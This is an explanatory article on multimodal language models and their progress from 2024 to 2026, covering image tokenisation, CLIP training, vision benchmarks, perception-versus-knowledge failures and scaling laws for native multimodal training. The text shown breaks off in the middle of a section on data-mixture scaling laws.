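# Multimodal large language models and the pace of their progress in the mid-2020s

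## What multimodal language models are and what would count as dramatic progress

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that also accepts images, and often video or sound, as input. Each kind of input or output is called a modality. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, so a user can photograph a leaking tap, ask which part to buy and get a sensible written answer. Since 2023, forecasters have disagreed about the models' progress in the mid-2020s (2024 to 2026) and about how much more to expect in the near term (the year or two after December 2026). Some expected pictures and sound to make the models much more capable, while others expected them mainly to make the models more convenient to use.

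The main part of a multimodal language model is the language model itself, a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, which the network represents as a vector, a long list of numbers. A chatbot writes all its text by repeatedly running the network, picking one token according to the probabilities, and adding it to the sequence.

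Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text. If it gave probability p to the actual next token, its penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that the average penalty falls. The model picks up grammar and geography without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token.

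Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model writes many answers to a problem, a person or a program judges them, and training makes the rewarded kind of answer more likely. Companies used RL to teach models to write long stretches of reasoning tokens, the text a model writes before it answers.

Adding image input hardly changes the language model itself. A second network, the vision encoder, turns the image into vectors of the same length as those that represent words, and the language model processes both in one sequence. The image vectors also count as tokens, and users pay for them. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) calculated in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* that having a cheap Google model describe all 68,000 photos in a personal library would cost $1.68, with each photo taking 260 input tokens, about as many as 200 English words. Models usually receive video as a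 series of still frames, and sound as vectors that represent short slices of the recording.

A product can seem multimodal when its language model is not. ChatGPT added a voice feature in September 2023, but a separate program transcribed the user's speech and another read the reply aloud. The language model in between "just saw text", as Willison puts it, so it could not detect a sarcastic tone or a cough.

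Engineers have two main ways to build a true multimodal model. In late fusion, they join a separately trained vision encoder to a finished language model and fine-tune the pair with a short round of extra training. In native multimodal training, they train one model on text and other modalities together from the start. Late fusion is much cheaper, and a good deal of the 2023 argument was about whether it also produces much worse models.

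### From CLIP to December 2026

The main ingredients existed before 2023. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match images with captions, but it could not generate text. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) connected a similar image encoder to a pretrained language model and could answer questions about pictures and video. That same year, DeepMind trained Gato, a small network that handled text, images, computer games and robot control.

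OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but did not give developers GPT-4 with vision until that November. Google released Gemini on 6 December, with multimodality as a big selling point. Fortune (2023) described Gemini as the start of an era in which multimodality "will be the norm". The release offered little evidence to settle the argument about native training. Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* pointed out that Google's 62-page white paper gave only four paragraphs to the architecture. The public could try only the middle version, which was about as good as the older GPT-3.5. The strongest version was not due until the new year.

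Fortune's prediction came true within a year. According to Willison, almost every significant company in the field released a multimodal model in 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March, and Google followed with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took video and sound as well as images. By September, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta had released open models. On 13 May, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which took in speech and answered in speech with no transcript in between. In December, OpenAI and Google let users point a phone camera at something and talk about it live.

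Meanwhile, OpenAI released the first o1 models on 12 September 2024. These models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, so using more computation to answer a question improves the result. Alibaba applied this approach to images with QvQ on 24 December. In 2025 more models began to reason about images, including open ones such as Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5V, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning.

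The leading models of December 2026 came out within about five weeks. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's latest frontier model on 13 October. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), published the same day, reports a score of 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about objects in three-dimensional space, which was higher than any other frontier model's score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November and lists vision, coding and reasoning among the areas of improvement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for the hardest projects and lists better computer use among its selling points.

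OpenAI's most capable public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, accepts only text and still images, which is a little surprising three years after the excitement about models that see and hear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the model's predecessor, lists text and images as inputs and marks audio and video as "not supported". The software directory TrustList, in *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists the same inputs for the new version.

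### Leap or accessory

The 2023 essay *Gemini will bring the next big timeline update* makes a short case for a leap. A "timeline" is an estimate of how soon AI will match people in every area. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had pointed out that GPT-4 could not visualize how interlocking gears turn, and took this as a sign of how far away such AI was. The essay attributes the failure to a gap in the training data, because GPT-4 had not yet been trained on video, and argues that adding video should fix it.

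The essay is sceptical of late fusion. It argues that joining an encoder to a finished model and fine-tuning adds no intelligence: "It only adds eyes or ears or gears." The hope for progress rested entirely on native training, on the theory that a model could extract new problem-solving skill from images and video as it already had from text. Optimists and sceptics both thought an add-on would leave the core model unchanged, but they disagreed about whether anything better was coming.

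A reader replied that Gemini might matter less than the essay suggested, because scaffolding could greatly improve language models without adding new kinds of input. Scaffolding here means scripts that prompt a model to reason in steps and call outside tools. After Gemini's release, one commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* found it disappointing and advised people to lower their expectations of future models.

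The essay contains a rough test of its thesis. If the AI boom fizzled, it would very likely be because multimodality had brought little benefit, because nobody could work out how to do it properly, or perhaps because doing it properly required too much computing. The boom did not fizzle, but that doesn't show that multimodality produced the leap, since the boom could also have continued if multimodality had disappointed and something else had driven progress. Reasoning tokens are an obvious candidate, as they arrived in the same years and are closely related to what the reader who replied was describing.

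### Three questions that could come out "no"

If "dramatic" is to mean anything, it must be possible for progress to fall short of it. Three questions do the job:

1. How fast do errors fall on a fixed test, measured against people?
2. Do the gains carry over to new tests and to real work?
3. Do the added modalities make the model better at anything besides seeing?

Suppose a researcher photographs 200 market stalls and writes one question about each, such as how many melons are left or which crate stands behind the scales. The photos and questions form a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks used to score and compare models. Volunteers then answer the questions, with one minute per photo and no magnifying glass, and get 184 right on average, or 92%. This score is the human baseline, and it holds only for those conditions, since the volunteers would do better with five minutes and a magnifying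 glass.

The best model gets 80 right in the first year, 140 in the second, 170 in the third and 185 in the fourth, when it matches people. Its errors halve every year, from 120 to 60, 30 and then 15. In this sense, a rise from 85% to 92.5% is as large as one from 40% to 70%. A chart of the scores would seem to show progress slowing, because the gains in percentage points are 30, 15 and then 7.5.

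Suppose also that the researcher's answer key is wrong on ten of the 200 questions. A perfect model would then score 190, and ten of the fourth-year model's 15 errors are the researcher's. If a rival scores 187, the two-point difference doesn't show which model interprets images better. The benchmark has reached saturation, meaning that top scores are so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates models.

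Real benchmarks also have this problem. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on the state of AI, cites a review that found invalid-question rates from 2% to 42% on well-known tests. The 42% is for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It probably overstates the problem, because the accompanying chart labels the figures "precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty items among the 50 that a detection method ranked most suspect. Still, a score of 97% on a test with a few invalid questions may be as good as perfect.

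Progress could fairly be called dramatic if models started far behind people and drew level within the three years from 2024 to 2026. Whether they have done so depends heavily on the test. On OSWorld, where models carry out tasks on a computer, Stanford HAI reports that their success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% by 2025, compared with about 72% for people. But on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model in early 2026 was right only 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

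This is one reason to ask whether gains carry over. Another is that fixed tests quickly become too easy. Stanford HAI finds that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. A third is that a score can rise because the model was trained on the test questions. The disappointed commenter on Gemini complained that companies train on whatever data they can get and don't disclose it, so outsiders cannot check whether it included the test questions. A new test that nobody could have trained on partly solves this problem, but real work is a better check.

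The gap can be wide in robotics. According to Stanford HAI, robot manipulation had reached 89.4% success on a standard set of simulated tasks by 2025, while robots in real homes managed 12% of household tasks. The tasks differ, so the figures don't measure how much performance drops outside simulation, but they suggest that a high simulation score is a poor guide to performance in homes. Company demonstrations need the same caution. Rao shows Gemini 4 Argon steering a four-legged robot that steps on the pedal of a rubbish bin and drops in soda cans, after practice in a simulated copy of the bin. The film is impressive, but it doesn't show how often the robot fails.

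A model can also become more useful without any deeper change. Willison thinks that people who say language models have stopped improving often overlook what images, audio and video let them do. That seems right, and it would count as a "yes" on real work. It would not show a leap of the kind the 2023 essay hoped for, because adding good vision alone would also make a model more useful.

The two camps disagree only about abilities other than seeing. If a model learns something general from pictures and video, it should get better at tasks without pictures, such as writing a geometry proof in words or planning how to pack a van. A clean experiment would train two models on the same text, train one of them on images as well, and compare the two on text alone. It would also have to specify whether the image training uses extra computing or computing taken away from text. Comparing a 2023 model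 with a 2026 model wouldn't isolate the effect of images, since nearly everything else about the models changed as well.

GPT-6.2 Astra's list of inputs leaves out sound and video, which is weak evidence that they don't make a model much better all round. If they did, one might expect OpenAI to build them into the model it sells for the hardest work. But the list covers only what customers may send, and OpenAI could have trained the model on any amount of video without accepting it as input.

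## How an image becomes input to a language model, and what is lost

Still images are the only input besides text that all the leading models accept. Every step in converting an image into the vectors that the language model receives can lose detail, and researchers still disagree about which step loses the most.

The companies behind the leading models publish little about how their models take in images. The best-documented example is LLaVA, an open model from 2023. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026) describes LLaVA's design as the dominant one.

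### From pixels to tokens

LLaVA-1.5 takes in pictures at 336×336 pixels and cuts each one into patches of 14×14 pixels. Since 336/14 = 24, there are 24×24 = 576 patches. Each patch consists of 14×14×3 = 588 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at every pixel.

The vision encoder turns those 588 numbers into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds information about the patch's position in the picture. The 576 vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mix of the others, a mechanism called attention. A patch of brown fur on its own could be a rug, but if the next patch shows an ear, the fur patch's vector comes to represent part of a dog.

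A small network called the projector then expands each vector to 4,096 numbers, the length of a word vector in the smaller LLaVA-1.5. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) note in *Process then Retrieve* that projected image vectors start out almost at right angles to word vectors, so they occupy a separate region rather than matching words. Inside the language model, further attention layers let the text of the question draw on the 576 image vectors.

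In this design, the encoder processes the image without using the question, so it produces the same 576 vectors whether the user asks about the breed of a dog or the number of spokes in the bicycle wheel behind it.

Resizing is the simplest way an image loses detail. A phone photo 4,032 pixels wide must shrink twelvefold to fit into 336 pixels. A 12-pixel gap between two objects becomes one pixel wide, and a 4-pixel gap becomes a third of a pixel and blurs into its surroundings, where no later step can recover it.

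Detail can also be lost even when the image keeps all its pixels. Suppose a 336×336 picture shows a horizontal black bar, 14 pixels thick, that lies exactly along one row of patches and has a 4-pixel break in it. The break can start at any of 14 positions relative to the patch edges, and in 11 of them it falls entirely inside one patch. In those cases, filling it in would change 4×14 = 56 of the picture's 112,896 pixels, or 0.05%, and the raw input to just one of the 576 tokens. The language model gets a single vector for the break and the parts of the bar beside it in that patch, plus whatever traces of them the neighbouring vectors have picked up.

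That vector is large enough to represent a 4-pixel gap, since it holds 1,024 numbers and the input had only 588. Whether it does represent the gap depends on what the encoder learned to keep.

### What training on captions keeps

LLaVA uses the image encoder from CLIP, OpenAI's caption-matching model. Each step of CLIP's training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs. The image encoder turns image i into a single summary vector uᵢ, and a text encoder turns caption j into a vector vⱼ, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is sᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ/τ, where τ is a small number that the training also adjusts. The contrastive loss is

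L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability of picking the right caption for image i out of all N captions, and the second contains the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The penalty is therefore −ln p, as in text pretraining, except that p is now the probability of the correct match instead of the correct next token.

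If τ is 0.01, and every correct pair has a dot product of 0.30 and every wrong pair 0.20, each wrong caption gets e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, times the weight of the right one. With four pairs in the batch, the right caption has a probability of 99.99% and the penalty is practically zero. With 32,768 pairs, as in CLIP's batches, the small weights of the wrong captions add up, so the probability falls to 40% and the penalty rises to 0.91. A large batch is likely to contain both a beagle and a basset hound, so the encoder has to tell them apart.

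Training rewards the encoder only for preserving differences that show up in captions. If the broken bar and the unbroken bar would both have the caption "a black line on a white background", the encoder can give them identical vectors without increasing the loss. People who write "my dog at the beach" seldom add which way the dog is facing or how far it is from the water. Some of that detail survives anyway, because it helps with something captions do mention or because nothing in the training removed it. LLaVA has a slightly better chance of receiving such detail because it uses the patch vectors from just before the encoder's last layer instead of the single summary vector.

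### The blind spots of 2024

Three benchmarks from 2024 made these weaknesses widely known. To build the most direct one, MMVP, Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of images that had nearly the same vector in CLIP but clearly different vectors in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They then wrote questions about the visible difference, such as which way an animal faces. A model earns credit for each of the 150 pairs only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing between two options yields 25%. People scored 95.7%, and GPT-4 with vision scored 38.7%.

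*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, 2024) tests models on images that contain little besides geometric shapes. In the test, BlindTest, models count the intersections of two lines or the circles in a pattern like the Olympic logo. Four leading models averaged 58.07% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%. Models did worst when shapes overlapped or were close together, as the patch arithmetic would suggest. But the errors persisted across image resolutions and line widths, so small images can't be the whole explanation.

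BLINK turned 14 classical computer vision tasks into multiple-choice questions. One task is to pick which of two marked points is closer to the camera, and another is to pick the piece that completes a picture. People answered about 96% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with vision 51%, while guessing would have given 38%.

These results were real, but they reveal little about how often the models went wrong on ordinary photos, because both tests were built by looking for failures. Tong and colleagues chose image pairs that CLIP confused. TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024) quotes one of BlindTest's creators as saying that the team began with maps and graphs and kept simplifying "to the simplest form that still causes VLMs [vision-language models] to struggle". "Blind" is also a strong word for a model that gets 78% right, and the 100% given for people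 on BlindTest was an expected score, not a measured one.

### Compared with specialist vision systems

Computer vision had its own tests long before chatbots, with systems built for each. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) at EPFL in Lausanne ran general models on these tests. Most of the models answer in text, but the tests require boxes or a label for every pixel, so the researchers broke each task into questions that a model could answer in words.

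To find a sheep, for instance, they first asked the model which objects were in the picture. They then cut the picture into a 3×3 grid, asked whether each cell contained any sheep, discarded the empty cells and repeated the process on what remained. GPT-4o scored 17.7 on detection when asked directly for the coordinates of a box, and 60.6 with the grid.

Under AP50, the detection score, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 10×10 pixels, a prediction 3 pixels to the side of the true box passes (70/130 = 0.54), but one 4 pixels to the side fails (60/140 = 0.43). Segmentation, or labelling every pixel, is scored with the same ratio, averaged over kinds of object. For depth, the table gives the share of pairs of regions that the model ranked correctly by distance. The grid and similar shortcuts lose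 some precision, so the researchers also ran the specialist systems through the same procedure.

| Task | GPT-4o | Specialist, same procedure | Guess from a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AP50) | 60.6 | 90.1 | about 0 |
| Segmentation (overlap, %) | 44.9 | 60.6 | about 0 |
| Depth (pairs correct, %) | 70.6 | 93.7 | 54.2 |

GPT-4o closed about two thirds of the gap between the blank-image guess and the specialist's score on detection, three quarters on segmentation and only two fifths on depth. One would expect this pattern from training on captions, which often name objects but rarely include distances. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes reasoning tokens, scored lower than GPT-4o on detection and segmentation but higher on depth, at 74.1%.

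Some of the errors were systematic. Given a blank image, models tended to judge higher points as farther away, and several confused surfaces facing left with surfaces facing right. Ramachandran and colleagues also tested photos that were put online after the models' release. The models did well on those too, so memorized test images probably don't explain the scores.

The detection test somewhat favored the general models because it used only pictures with a single example of each kind of object, so no model had to distinguish between several sheep in the same picture. Even so, Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that the models were "respectable generalists", which seems fair for systems not built for these tasks.

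### What improved by late 2026

OpenAI's models were still weak at drawing boxes around objects well into 2026, and then they improved abruptly. Skalski (2026), in *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, reports tests by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools. On a detection measure that uses the same half-overlap rule, GPT-5.5 scored 13.8 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.2. Sol also found most of the objects in pictures of tightly packed eggs and pills. Such scenes are hard for a language model because it writes every box as text, so more objects mean a longer answer and more chances for error.

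A good part of the threefold jump in the detection scores of OpenAI's models probably came from learning to write down locations, rather than from seeing better. Counting, which needs no coordinates, rose only from 64.9% to 73.0% in the same tests. The cheaper Terra and Luna models scored 44.7 and 43.3 on detection, almost as high as Sol, which suggests training aimed at this skill more than a generally stronger model. Asking for coordinates in the wrong format lowered GPT-5.6's score by around 15 points, nearly half the size of the improvement. OpenAI had a good reason to work on coordinates, since a model that operates a computer has to specify where to click.

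A second benchmark, PerceptionBench, supports this reading. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published it in summer 2026, and it scores basic visual skills separately. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces results from PerceptionBench's official leaderboard as of 21 September. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for locating things rose from 65.8% to 76.7%, the largest gain among seven skills. Scores rose from 55.8% to 62.4% for counting, from 48.8% to 55.5% for judging depth, and only from 65.6% to 67.0% for comparing things.

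Sol had the best score of eight leading models on six of the seven skills. Moonshot's own Kimi K3 generally came close but led on none, which is some reassurance that the company didn't design the test to favor its model. Depth was the lowest of the seven scores for five of the eight models, including Sol. The depth questions may simply be harder than the others, but GPT-4o was also weak at depth.

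Those scores predate the models of October and November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests these newer models on 161 questions about scientific images, and lets them run code and inspect the picture with tools. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 questions (64%) answered correctly on all three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra answered 101. The questions require scientific interpretation as well as sight, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a visual error. Still, Artificial Analysis found that models often made mistakes even after inspecting the images at length.

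It is much harder for a model to describe a whole image correctly than to get any one detail right. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) has models describe pictures and checks the descriptions against more than 10,000 small facts, some essential and others chosen because models often get them wrong. Models often pass the individual checks but fail when all the essential facts have to be right together. Much of this is simple arithmetic, since a model that gets each of ten facts right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. The 60% is the relevant figure for someone who wants a parts list from a photo of a machine.

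Smaller models are even more prone to error. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one model write questions about everyday photos to make another answer incorrectly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, got 32% of the valid questions wrong even before the questioner was specially trained. This figure is rough because an automated judge marked the answers, and it agreed with human judges on only 75% of those they checked.

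### Failing to see or failing to know

A wrong answer about a picture doesn't show why the model got it wrong. A model that places a palace in the wrong city may have mistaken it for another palace, or recognized it but not known where it is. Moonshot AI's *Measuring Atomic World Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models* avoids this ambiguity by testing only whether a model can name what a picture shows, without requiring any reasoning.

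In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used factual questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. As a blind control, they replaced each picture with a white canvas and dropped every question that any of the models still answered correctly. This left 4,863 questions about popular subjects and 2,116 about species.

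The researchers then tested whether each model recognized the subject of the image. To pass, the model had to answer yes to "Is the plant in the image...?" when the question contained the right name, and no for each of three wrong names. If it passed but had answered the original question incorrectly, they asked that question again with the name included, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?"

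Missing knowledge was the most common problem. In 37% to 38% of the questions about popular subjects and 51% to 64% of those about species, the models recognized the subject but got the fact wrong even when given the name. Depending on the model, they failed to recognize the subject in 9% to 23% of the questions about popular subjects and 6% to 26% of those about species. In another 13% to 21%, they answered correctly once the question contained the name, so they knew the fact but couldn't recall it from the picture.

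Vo and colleagues probably attribute too large a share of the errors to missing knowledge. Confirming a name is easier than producing it, and a model that has only roughly identified the kind of moth in an image might still answer yes to "Pale Tussock Moth" and no to three random insects. They acknowledge that a model may pass this check with a representation too coarse to answer the question. Small models also encode fewer facts than the leading ones, so poor vision would probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors in a larger model.

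A model can sometimes retrieve a fact when given a name but not when given a picture, because it processes its input layer by layer and can't return to an earlier layer within the same pass. When the input contains the words "Tom Cruise", the early layers retrieve facts about him and the later layers use them. When it contains a photo of him, the network identifies him only in the middle or late layers, after the data has passed the layers that would have retrieved his date of birth. If the model first writes down his name, the name becomes text input for the next pass, and the early layers can retrieve the facts. Vo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which writing the name first improved the answers.

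Measurements inside the models fit this account. Shanbhag and colleagues took image vectors from the early layers of PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, and used them to replace the image vectors in late layers. The model's output barely changed, but when they did the same with text vectors, it changed beyond recognition. The language model apparently transforms text vectors a lot and image vectors rather little, because image vectors arrive from the encoder close to their final form. Liu and Wu found that image vectors in LLaVA-1.5 also changed only slightly from one layer to the next.

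The two studies differ on when the text draws on the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of the text's attention that went to the image fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.07 four layers later. In PaliGemma, attention to the image stayed low for most of the network and rose near the end. The studies measured attention differently, and Shanbhag and colleagues used only 100 to 200 images for most of their experiments, so the timing remains uncertain.

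If the language model does so little to the image vectors, it will struggle to recover anything the encoder has dropped. *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* tested this with pictures that people find easy, such as images containing hidden text. Worked examples and further training of the language model didn't help, but fine-tuning the vision encoder quickly did. The encoder was the bottleneck in these tests, but hidden text is an unusual thing to look for, so the result doesn't mean that encoders cause most everyday errors.

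Some reasoning benchmarks may partly test perception. In ARC puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few small grids of coloured squares. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that models do badly on these puzzles mainly because they misperceive the grids. If they are right, a better image encoder could raise a model's score without improving its reasoning.

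### Paying for detail in tokens

Feeding in more pixels preserves more detail, but the number of tokens grows with the area of the image. At 14 pixels per patch side, a 336×336 image makes 576 tokens, a 672×672 image 2,304 and a 1,344×1,344 image 9,216. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so its computation grows 16-fold each time the image's sides double. PaliGemma's 448×448 input is near the low end of this range, at 1,024 tokens.

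Encoders that work at native resolution, meaning the picture's own size and shape, use tokens more efficiently. A till receipt of 140×700 pixels takes 10×50 = 500 patches and keeps its small print. Squeezing it into a 336-pixel square would take 576 patches and halve its height. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes Moonshot's encoder of this type. The model scored 83.2 on a test of reading infographics but only 34.5 on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests the ability to locate small targets on crowded professional screens.

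Large images can also cause errors. Roboflow found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes drew boxes in neat rows unrelated to the objects in the image. According to Skalski, OpenAI confirmed that the model becomes less stable on images of around 2,000×2,000 pixels or more, especially at low reasoning effort. With LLaVA's patch size, an image that large would take about 20,000 tokens. More reasoning makes Sol more stable but uses even more tokens. Shrinking the image first avoids the problem but loses detail. Cropping keeps the detail in the part that matters, but requires a person or program to know which part that is.

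A better encoder can help without extra pixels. Tong and colleagues tried using DINOv2's vectors alongside CLIP's, since each set might contain details missing from the other. Putting both full sets into the sequence doubles the number of image tokens. Fine-tuning the encoder, as in the hidden-text experiment, adds no tokens. Native multimodal training goes further by training all parts of the model together on images.

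Other researchers try to reduce the computation each image requires. Some methods discard the image tokens that receive little attention after the first couple of layers. Liu and Wu keep all 576 tokens but skip 13 of the language model's 32 layers for them, which cut LLaVA-1.5's running time by 28% and left its average score on six common benchmarks nearly unchanged. Such averages are a weak check on fine detail because few of the questions depend on a single patch, so a method that discarded the patch with the broken bar would lose hardly any points.

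## Training on text, images and video together

A better encoder improves a model's vision, but the bigger hope in 2023 was that native multimodal training would also improve its reasoning. *Gemini will bring the next big timeline update* bases this hope on the theory that intelligence emerges in pretraining when a network learns to solve a huge number of tiny problems. Text contains many useful ones. To predict the next word of a recipe, for example, a model has to keep track of what is already in the bowl. Video contains different problems, such as working out which way the third gear turns when the first turns clockwise. A model that had to solve them might build new "problem solving circuits" and use these on other tasks.

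The essay argues that late fusion couldn't do this because an encoder trained on captions passes on little that the language model couldn't have learned from text. This slightly overstates the case, since CLIP's vectors keep some other detail, but a short round of fine-tuning does seem unlikely to build many new circuits.

The evidence at the time was thin. The essay calls DeepMind's Gato a "mildly convincing" proof of concept, and Gato was too small to prove much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists Gato's training at 4.0×10²¹ arithmetic operations. Training Google's PaLM, a text model from the month before, took about 600 times as many.

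The reader who put scaffolding first could point to recent examples. HuggingGPT lets a language model call other AI models as tools, and Tree of Thoughts has it explore several lines of reasoning before choosing one. The reader also suggested that a generative network could simulate the gears and the language model could interpret the simulation. The language model would have to see well enough to interpret it correctly, but it wouldn't need any new circuits learned from video.

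Yann LeCun's gears example is part of a broader objection that models trained on language don't understand the physical world. One reason to believe this is that people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as that a mug's handle moves with the mug. If missing visual data is the cause, as the essay argues, training on images should improve a model's answers to spatial problems, even those posed in words.

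Other sceptics doubt that combining unrelated datasets in one large model will produce anything useful, because the model has to learn how the modalities relate, and separate collections of images and text don't show this. Optimists reply that models combining a tumour's genetic data with microscope images already predict survival better than models that use only one. But both kinds of data come from the same patients, so the example supports the sceptics' point that pairing matters.

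### What each method trains

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, describe a typical late-fusion recipe:

1. Pretrain a language model on text, and take an image encoder that someone has already trained on captioned pictures.
2. Freeze both, so that their parameters can't change, and train only the projector between them on a million image-caption pairs. The error signal travels back through the frozen language model and adjusts the projector until it produces vectors that the language model can use.
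3. Unfreeze the language model and fine-tune it on 3.5 million instructions with answers, about 2 million of which involve an image. The peak learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, is 25 times lower than in the previous stage.

Adding the ability to process images this way takes little extra training. At 576 tokens per image, the last two stages involve about 1.7 billion image tokens, while the language model in most of the experiments had already processed 30 billion text tokens, and the longest run used a trillion.

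Training a language model on images can weaken its reasoning, though. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on image-text examples alone lowered its score by 23.5 points on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and by 15.0 points on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Its general knowledge hardly changed. The usual remedy is to mix text-only examples into the fine-tuning data, and they make up 1.5 million of the 3.5 million examples in Han's recipe.

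Native training starts without pretrained parts, so it has none to preserve. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use no image encoder. They cut each image into patches of 32×32 pixels, and a single layer converts the 3,072 numbers in each patch into a token vector. One network processes both image and text tokens, and all its parameters train together from the start. Their largest training mixture has 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal tokens include the text of captions and illustrated web pages.

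Other native models convert a picture into discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They can then predict image tokens the same way they predict words, which lets them produce pictures as well as read them.

A common estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. By this estimate, adding 75 billion tokens to 250 billion raises the compute by 30%. The developer of a native multimodal model also has to choose the data mixture before training begins, whereas the developer of a late-fusion model can swap in a better encoder afterwards.

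In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to test whether a native model needs a separate encoder. They call the design with an encoder "late fusion", but in most of their comparisons every part starts from scratch, so both designs count as native training here. To estimate training compute for late fusion, they multiply the encoder's parameters by the number of image tokens, add the result to ND, and multiply the total by 6.

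With the same amount of computing, models with and without an encoder did about equally well. For both, the loss (the average prediction penalty) was proportional to C^−0.049, where C is the amount of computing, so ten times the computing cut the loss by about 11%. GPT-3, which learned from text alone, had an exponent of −0.048. Losses on different data aren't strictly comparable, but images didn't make the loss fall much faster. After fine-tuning, 1.5-billion-parameter models without an encoder averaged 47.6% on questions about pictures, and those with one averaged 46.8%.

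Shukor and colleagues also compared native training with starting from a language model that had already processed more than 2 trillion text tokens. The native model caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and illustrated documents. They conclude that native training could be cheaper, which is plausible if the comparison includes the cost of training the original language model. A company that needs the text model anyway would still save money by starting from it.

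### Competition and synergy

Researchers use scaling laws to measure what one modality costs or gives another. A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. For a single modality, the standard form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since no model can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. With larger exponents, the loss falls faster as model size or data grows.

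Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, extended the formula to two modalities. They fitted it to over 250 training runs on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code:

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − S + A′/N^α′ + B′/(D₁ + D₂)^β′

The bracket gives the average loss of two separate models. S is the synergy, the most that learning one modality can help with the other. The last two terms are the competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. If S is 0.10 and the competition terms are 0.08 and 0.06, joint training raises the loss by 0.04. If a larger model and more data halve both terms, joint training lowers the loss by 0.03. The "competition barrier" is the point where synergy and competition are equal.

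For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute with 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate models. The prediction was impressive, but it is weak support for the 2023 essay. Speech consists of words, so it is about the easiest modality to combine with text. The formula also averages the two losses, so a gain could come entirely from better predictions of speech.

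Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, separate the two directions. They ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. In their law, the other modalities change the effective size of the model and the effective amount of data. For text mixed with images, it becomes

L = E + A/[N·exp(c·s)]^α + B/[D·exp(v·s)]^β

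Here s is the share of image tokens in the mixture. The fitted values for text are c = −0.46, v = −0.558 and α = β = 0.34. Both c and v are negative, so images compete with text.

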